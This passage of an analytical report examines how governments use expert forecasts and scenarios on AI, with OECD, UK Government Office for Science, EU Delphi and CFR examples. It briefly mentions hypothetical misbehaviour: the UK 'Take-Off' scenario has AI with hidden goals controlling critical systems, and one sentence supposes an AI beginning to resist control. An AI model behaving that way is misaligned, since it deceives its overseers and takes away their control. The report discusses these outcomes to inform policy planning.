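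| Basic income of $1,000 a month for every adult | 0 | −2 |
| Federal spending of 0.4% of GDP on AI research and infrastructure | +0.2 to +0.3 | 0 |
| Tax on heavy users of electricity for AI | 0 | 0 |
| Guaranteed federal job at $15 an hour or more | 0 | +1 to +2 |

Among 270 million adults, a rise of half a percentage point adds about 1.35 million people to the labour force, and a rise of two points adds 5.4 million. A median of zero may mean that most economists expected no effect, or that they disagreed about whether the effect would be good or bad.

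The economists' policy preferences did not follow from their estimates. They expected the job guarantee to do the most for participation, but only 13.7% of them supported it, compared with 57.1% of the public. They expected better unemployment benefits to improve neither measure, yet 62.3% were in favour, some of them because benefits keep society stable. Unemployment insurance is meant to protect people who lose their jobs, so a forecast of how many families it would keep out of poverty would have been more useful to a minister considering it. Retraining had the most support among the economists, at 71.8%, although several doubted that programmes could keep up if AI advanced quickly.

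### Which answers can guide a decision, and which anyone can score

The biosecurity panel's answers are more useful to someone deciding now, because they concern a specific danger and named safeguards, and the possible benefit is so large that even a very inaccurate estimate could be enough to decide on. Even if the experts overestimated the package's effect tenfold, the package would still be worth $500 million a year to the official who puts the chance of the dangerous capability at 5%. The economists' estimates are small enough that modest errors could change the decision. A retraining programme may be worth its payroll tax if it adds half a point to participation, but perhaps not if it adds a tenth of a point.

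The economists' panel is easier to score, at least in part.

| Forecast | When anyone can score it |
|---|---|
| AI matches the best team of virologists | 2025, when it proved far too late |
| Result of the novice trial | 2026, when it proved too high |
| Chance that Washington adopts each of the six policies by the end of 2026 | January 2027 |
| American growth from 2025 to 2029 | 2030 |
| The same, assuming rapid AI progress | 2030, if progress is rapid |
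| Yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic | Not within a useful time |
| Effect of safeguards or economic policies | Only with an experiment or a close substitute |

The epidemic forecast is hard to score because the event is rare. If the true risk is 0.3% a year, there is a 94% chance of getting through 20 years without such an epidemic. If it is 1.5%, the chance is still 74%, so 20 years without one would barely help an official decide which figure had been right.

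The policies' effects would be hard to distinguish from forecast error. The economists' combined forecast for labour force participation in 2030 has a standard deviation of about four percentage points. If Congress passed the retraining grants and participation turned out half a point higher than expected, nobody could tell whether the grants were responsible.

Governments can measure such effects on a smaller scale. One study that Karger and colleagues cite examined an American programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade by comparing people just on either side of the cut-off for receiving help. The programme shortened unemployment by more than three months on average and raised workers' total earnings by over $18,000. A labour ministry could run a similar test for AI by offering retraining grants to a random half of the applicants in a few regions. If it first asked economists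 and superforecasters to predict the result, as FRI did with the novice trial, it would also learn whose estimates of a policy's effect to trust before deciding on a national programme.

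## Advice and scenarios without scored forecasts: the OECD, the United Kingdom and an EU Delphi

Governments that want advice on the future of AI usually ask experts what matters, what could happen and what to do about it, and seldom commission studies like those two panels. The experts give them a list of priorities or a set of scenarios, which rarely contains a probability that anyone could score afterwards.

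### How the OECD ranked 131 possibilities

In July 2023 the OECD, an international organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, convened an Expert Group on AI Futures. Its 54 members came from at least 21 countries and worked in government, business, universities and civil society. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, Francesca Rossi of IBM and the German official Michael Schönstein chaired the group. People from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and the campaign group Access Now attended the first meeting, as did Toby Ord, the philosopher whose risk estimates preceded the 2022 tournament. The OECD published the members' names and described the mix it wanted, but gave no selection criteria, so readers can't tell, as they can with LEAP, whom the organisers passed over or who declined.

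The group advises the OECD informally. According to the OECD (2023), it meets for 90 minutes every six to eight weeks to discuss topics that staff and the co-chairs propose. The published summaries do not name speakers, which lets officials and company staff talk freely but also means that no member builds up a public record of being right or wrong.

The group's priorities came from a survey that began in August 2023. OECD staff collected possible benefits, risks and policy solutions from research and earlier events, and members suggested changes. The final list had 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 solutions. Members scored each item from 0 to 10 for importance and for actionability. Actionability meant how much a group of like-minded countries could achieve over the next 10 to 20 years if they had the political will. Items that scored high on both were classed as "policy opportunities", and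 important items that governments would struggle to influence were classed as needing "heightened attention". The OECD also calculated how much members disagreed about each item.

The instructions told members to weigh both the size of an impact and its probability, so the importance score combines two things that an official needs to know separately. A 1% chance of losing £100 billion and a 50% chance of losing £2 billion both have an expected cost of £1 billion, so a member could reasonably give both risks an 8. But an official would need protection against a rare disaster in the first case and a regular budget in the second. Two members could also give the same risk an 8 for different reasons, one thinking it likely but mild and the other thinking it unlikely but terrible, and the OECD's measure would show no disagreement between them.

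Some members pointed out that the survey paid little attention to the speed of change. Some also thought people had favoured subjects they already understood, such as AI safety, which might explain why risks scored somewhat higher than benefits.

The resulting report, the OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024), names ten priority benefits, ten priority risks and ten policy priorities. The benefits include faster scientific progress and higher productivity, and the risks include cyberattacks, disinformation and concentrated power. The policy priorities include clearer liability rules, "red lines" that AI must not cross, and investment in safety. The report also reviews what governments were already doing and where gaps remained, which may be more useful to an official than the ranking.

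### How the odds dropped out of the OECD's scenarios

Staff also used the survey to build scenarios. They took the most important fifth of the items, kept those in the top half for actionability, and turned them into desirable and undesirable futures. That filter suits a policy meeting, but it removes dangers that governments can do little to prevent, which may be the ones they most need to prepare for. According to the OECD (2025), the group's scenarios then became a key input to a meeting of the OECD's Global Strategy Group on how the world should govern AI.

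The OECD twice planned to add probabilities. In June 2024 it told members about an exercise with the forecasting company Hypermind. Experts would estimate the chances of the benefits and risks the group had identified, and the OECD would compare their estimates with superforecasters'. The exercise would have separated probability from importance, but the OECD does not appear to have published any results. In March 2025 it proposed a new set of scenarios for AI capabilities and planned to assess how likely each one was (OECD, 2025).

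The paper that followed has no such assessment. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, describe four scenarios.

| Scenario | What the leading AI systems can do in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take people hours, with unreliable results and a lot of human help |
| Progress slows | Clearly defined tasks that take people hours or days |
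| Progress continues | Many professional computer tasks that take people a month |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people in cognitive work |

Hobbs and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible but assign no probabilities, citing uncertainty. The experts they consulted had little confidence in their ability to predict the pace of progress. But probabilities can express uncertainty, and an expert with no idea which scenario will happen can give each one 25%. Without numbers, a reader can't tell whether the experts thought a stall had a 2% chance or a 40% chance. "Plausible" is as easy to misunderstand as the "fair chance" that Kennedy's advisers gave the Bay of Pigs invasion.

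Events soon ruled out part of the paper's range of scenarios. The paper used information up to October 2025, and in its first scenario AI capabilities stay at roughly that level until 2030. By February 2026, METR had estimated that a new model could complete software tasks that take human experts about 12 hours, succeeding half the time. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than the first scenario assumes.

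The scenarios also contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific review written for governments, according to the OECD's web page *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*.

### Five difficult futures for British officials

The British Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, built its first AI scenarios in 2023. It consulted more than 70 experts and worked quickly, because the government wanted the results for its AI Safety Summit that November. The office did not publish *AI 2030 Scenarios* until April 2025.

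The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) began with five critical uncertainties, meaning important factors that nobody could predict confidently: how capable AI would be, who would control it and have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how well countries would cooperate. Two extreme outcomes for each gave 32 possible combinations. The office compared every outcome with every other and removed combinations that made no sense, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they considered most varied and informative. The office scored each one from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

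| | AI Disappoints | AI "Wild West" | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Unpredictable Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How capable AI is | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| How open access is | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| How safe AI is | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| How widely people use it | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| How well countries cooperate | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Because the experts voted for variety, the most likely of the 13 combinations may not be among the five.

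The office deliberately left British government action out of its five scenarios, because a scenario that already included a new safety law could not help officials find out whether they needed one. It also left out largely favourable futures, because most of the experts thought that AI would go well only if governments acted. The office acknowledged that nobody could seriously expect the government to do nothing until 2030, so the scenarios are not evidence that the experts expected a bad outcome.

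The office suggested three ways to use the scenarios. In backcasting, officials describe the future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. In stress testing, they check how a policy would perform in each scenario. They can also test whether a plan would survive a sudden shock.

Officials could use the scenarios to find weaknesses in a policy, such as a licence for companies that train the most advanced models, without knowing how likely each scenario is. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, a few technology firms control the important systems, so inspectors could visit them all. In the "Wild West", many organisations, some of them under authoritarian governments, run their own systems, and the licence would miss most of them. In AI Disappoints, the licence would impose costs on a struggling industry to prevent dangers that hadn't appeared. Officials might then keep the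 licence but add rules for people who adapt and use models, as the Government Office for Science suggests for a world of powerful open-source AI.

The office also listed actions that would help in all five scenarios, such as reducing bias in AI systems, teaching people to use AI and working with other countries. Few people would object to these actions, and they are too general to prove mistaken in any scenario.

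### The scenarios and the AI of late 2026

In June 2026, the office replaced its first set of scenarios, 14 months after publishing it. In one of them, AI Disappoints, AI improved more slowly than many people expected, which no longer matched events. To explain the update, the office cited METR's estimate of the length of tasks AI can complete, which was 12 hours, up from about four minutes in March 2024.

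| New scenario | AI progress | Capability score | What happens by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | 1 | Little disruption and little economic benefit |
| Open Frontier | Slows | 1 | Models that anyone can download nearly match the best, and attackers gain more than defenders |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | 3 | The economy booms and most people keep their jobs |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | 3 | Many office workers lose their jobs while profits go abroad |
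| Take-Off | Accelerates | 5 | AI with hidden goals controls critical systems during an arms race |

The office added Augmented Growth to balance risks with opportunities, partly relaxing its earlier rule against favourable futures. It also treated job losses and AI use separately, because AI can spread widely without replacing many workers.

The new lower limit on capability already looks too low in one respect. In the first two scenarios, progress slows only after 2028, yet AI in 2030 is still poor at producing new insights and can't make scientific breakthroughs on its own. Within five months of publication, AI had been used to solve the Navier–Stokes problem and prove the Riemann hypothesis, although people had some part in this work and mathematics is unusually easy to check. The rest of the description, including AI's weakness at negotiation and at long tasks without a clear goal, may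 prove more accurate.

AI in late 2026 therefore sits at different levels of the office's scale for different kinds of work. In mathematics it resembles level 3, where AI far outperforms experts, but in other work it may be closer to level 1. In March 2025 the OECD had already recorded the view of members of its group that AI's effects would depend on exactly which capabilities it had. Hobbs and colleagues accordingly rate nine kinds of ability separately, including language, creativity and robotics. An official testing a policy on mathematical research or on care homes could likewise choose the level that suits the subject.

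The Government Office for Science said that the likelihood of each scenario was outside the scope of its report, but some of its findings imply that certain outcomes are more likely than others. It expects a few large companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI until 2030, which makes Open Frontier, the scenario where many companies and countries compete, seem unlikely. It also states that commercial and security pressures lead to rapid adoption "in most futures". This refers to most of the five scenarios the Office chose to write, but a reader could easily take it to mean that rapid adoption is probable.

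### What European specialists wanted and what they expected

For *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues at the think tank Demos Helsinki asked specialists in AI policy what they wanted to happen and what they expected to happen. The researchers wanted to know how European rules could keep working as AI changed. In April 2024 they invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions. Twenty-two answered the first questionnaire and 19 the second. Twelve of them answered both, so the panel had 29 members.

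The study is a Policy Delphi, a variant of the Delphi method designed to bring out the range of opinions rather than a consensus. Seven new people joined in the second round, where most of the questions were new and participants received only a general account of the first round's results. Nobody revised an earlier estimate, so the study was closer to two linked surveys than to an ordinary Delphi study.

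Participants rated how desirable and how likely various developments were, each on a five-point scale. The table shows how many chose one of the top two ratings.

| Statement | Desirable | Likely |
|---|---|---|
| Treaties or international bodies provide robust global AI governance by the end of the decade | 18 of 21 | 6 of 22 |
| AI develops too fast for governments over the next ten years, leaving gaps in regulation | 0 of 21 | 18 of 22 |
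| EU regulation hinders innovation and drives companies and workers abroad | 1 of 21 | 4 of 22 |

Ojanen and colleagues call the pattern in the first two rows a desirability-probability gap. They found the same gap for new ways of involving citizens in decisions about AI, such as citizens' panels, which most participants wanted but fewer expected. The third row is an exception, because participants thought its outcome was both undesirable and unlikely. Only two of the 22 participants worked in industry. A panel with more company executives might have been less confident that regulation was harmless, and Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that the panel's makeup may have increased its faith in regulation.

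When experts estimate how likely a policy is, they are partly forecasting what the officials in charge will do. If the European Commission dropped the idea of citizens' panels because experts thought them unlikely, the forecast would be right only because the Commission had acted on it. Officials would benefit more from knowing how likely the panels would be to succeed if the Commission tried them, and what stood in the way. The written comments provide some of this information. One participant wrote that citizens' views would matter only if there was a clear way for them to influence decisions.

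Participants gave more direct advice in the second round. Fifteen of 18 thought it important for the future of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, that the authorities have enough resources to enforce it. Eleven thought the same of a definition of AI that doesn't depend on today's technology, and nine of "sandboxes", where companies can try out products under a regulator's supervision. The EU has relied heavily on the last two to keep its law up to date. An official deciding between improving the law's wording and hiring more inspectors can use these answers even without probabilities.

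The forecasts are harder to use because they lack resolution criteria. In the first round, few participants thought safety concerns were likely to lead to severe restrictions on larger and more capable models "in the next few years". Ojanen and colleagues count the absence of such restrictions since then as evidence that the panel was right. In 2026, however, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, and readers could disagree about whether that was a severe restriction.

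The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed people who know more about foreign policy than about AI. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports 362 responses from CFR's members and partner institutes between April and June 2026. More than 80% expected the world's rules for AI to be fragmented in 2035, and respondents most often chose a deal between the United States and China as what would produce a binding agreement. They split 46% to 54% on whether two or three actors or dozens would be able to build the most advanced AI. Foreign policy specialists may know more than engineers about such questions, but only 39% of respondents considered themselves familiar with AI's technical development. Among those who gave these details, 84% lived in North America and 41% were at least 65. The questionnaire, CFR's *AI and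 the Next Global Order*, includes a precise question about whether a binding treaty with verification would be in force by 2035, but it allowed only verbal answers, from "very unlikely" to "very likely". CFR's summary that July reported that over 70% considered a serious accident the most likely trigger for change. The survey had asked only what an accident would do if it happened, so the figure doesn't show how likely an accident is or how it compares with other triggers.

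### Preparing for surprises or estimating their odds

Scenarios let people plan together without first agreeing on how likely each outcome is. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, sceptics and worried experts barely changed their estimates, but they could still have discussed what a government should do if an AI system began to resist control. The Government Office for Science argues that more data and calculation cannot resolve deep uncertainty, where even the range of possible outcomes is unknown.

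Scenarios also draw attention to outcomes that are easy to miss in a median forecast. LEAP's median forecast, for example, made an AI solution to a Millennium problem by the end of 2027 look unlikely. An official who considered only the most likely outcome would have had no reason to ask what her department would do if a solution came in 2026, as it did. A scenario can prompt her to ask, and some preparations are cheap if they start early.

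The drawback of scenarios is that they can't be wrong. The Government Office for Science expects the real future to include elements of all five of its scenarios, which would be true of almost any future. Six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5, allow 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, although many make little sense, so any one complete scenario is very unlikely. But details such as a stock market correction in 2028, or young people who prefer AI companions to friends, make a scenario easier to picture and perhaps to believe.

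Leaving out the odds also doesn't remove them from the decision. A minister who has to choose between policies will give some scenarios more weight than others, perhaps without noticing. Imagine that she can pay either for training or for insurance against losing a job to AI, and that her staff estimate these benefits:

| | AI progress slows | AI progress continues | AI progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
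| Training | £60 million | £40 million | £20 million |
| Insurance | £10 million | £50 million | £90 million |

If she treats the three speeds as equally likely, insurance is worth £50 million on average and training £40 million. If she instead gives equal weight to each of the office's five scenarios (two with slow progress, two with continued progress and one with accelerating progress), training is worth £44 million and insurance £42 million. The second result depends on how many scenarios the office wrote for each speed, which has nothing to do with how likely each speed is.

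She could avoid estimating odds by choosing the policy with the better worst case. That policy is training, which is worth at least £20 million, while insurance might be worth only £10 million. But under this rule she would choose training even if she were almost certain that progress would accelerate.

### Ways to combine scenarios with forecasts

The most direct way is to ask forecasters for the probability of each scenario, as the study of AI's economic effects did. If the minister used the economists' probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress (39%, 47% and 14%), training would be worth £45 million and insurance £40 million. These figures would be only a rough guide, because the economists' scenarios differ from hers. She also doesn't need exact odds, because if continued and accelerating progress are equally likely, training is the better choice whenever the chance of slow progress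 is above 44%.

Scenarios need to cover every possibility without overlapping if they are to be assigned probabilities. The British scenarios overlap, and the office notes that one could turn into another, so their probabilities would not have to add up to 100%. The office could assign probabilities to its three speeds of progress if it drew clear lines between them. The OECD had planned mutually exclusive scenarios in March 2025, which would have made it easier to assign probabilities later.

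Another way is to describe scenarios with a number that people already forecast. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate theirs with the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, and LEAP's experts forecast the same measure in its eighth survey. The median expert expected AI to pass eight hours in 2030, which is closest to the OECD's "progress slows" scenario. An official could use this comparison to see which scenario the experts' forecasts imply, though LEAP's experts have often underestimated such measures and software is only one kind of work.

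Forecasters can also estimate what would happen under each scenario, as they did for different speeds of AI progress in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey on major risks. An official who disagrees with the panel about the likely speed can still use its estimates of what would follow from each one.

Forecasts can also show which scenario is becoming more likely, as Foretell tried to do with its scenarios for 2025. Epoch AI describes the AI Digest survey as a way to track something close to the worldview of *AI 2027*. The British office tells officials to ask what they would need to measure to tell which future was approaching, and its scenarios include some usable measures. In Transformation Economy, the best downloadable models are about 18 months behind the leading ones, while in Open Frontier the gap has become much smaller. A department could ask forecasters how many months the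 gap will be at the end of 2028. If their median forecast fell from 15 months to three, the department would have reason to work on defences against misuse by people who can download a powerful model. It could later check whether the forecasters had been right.
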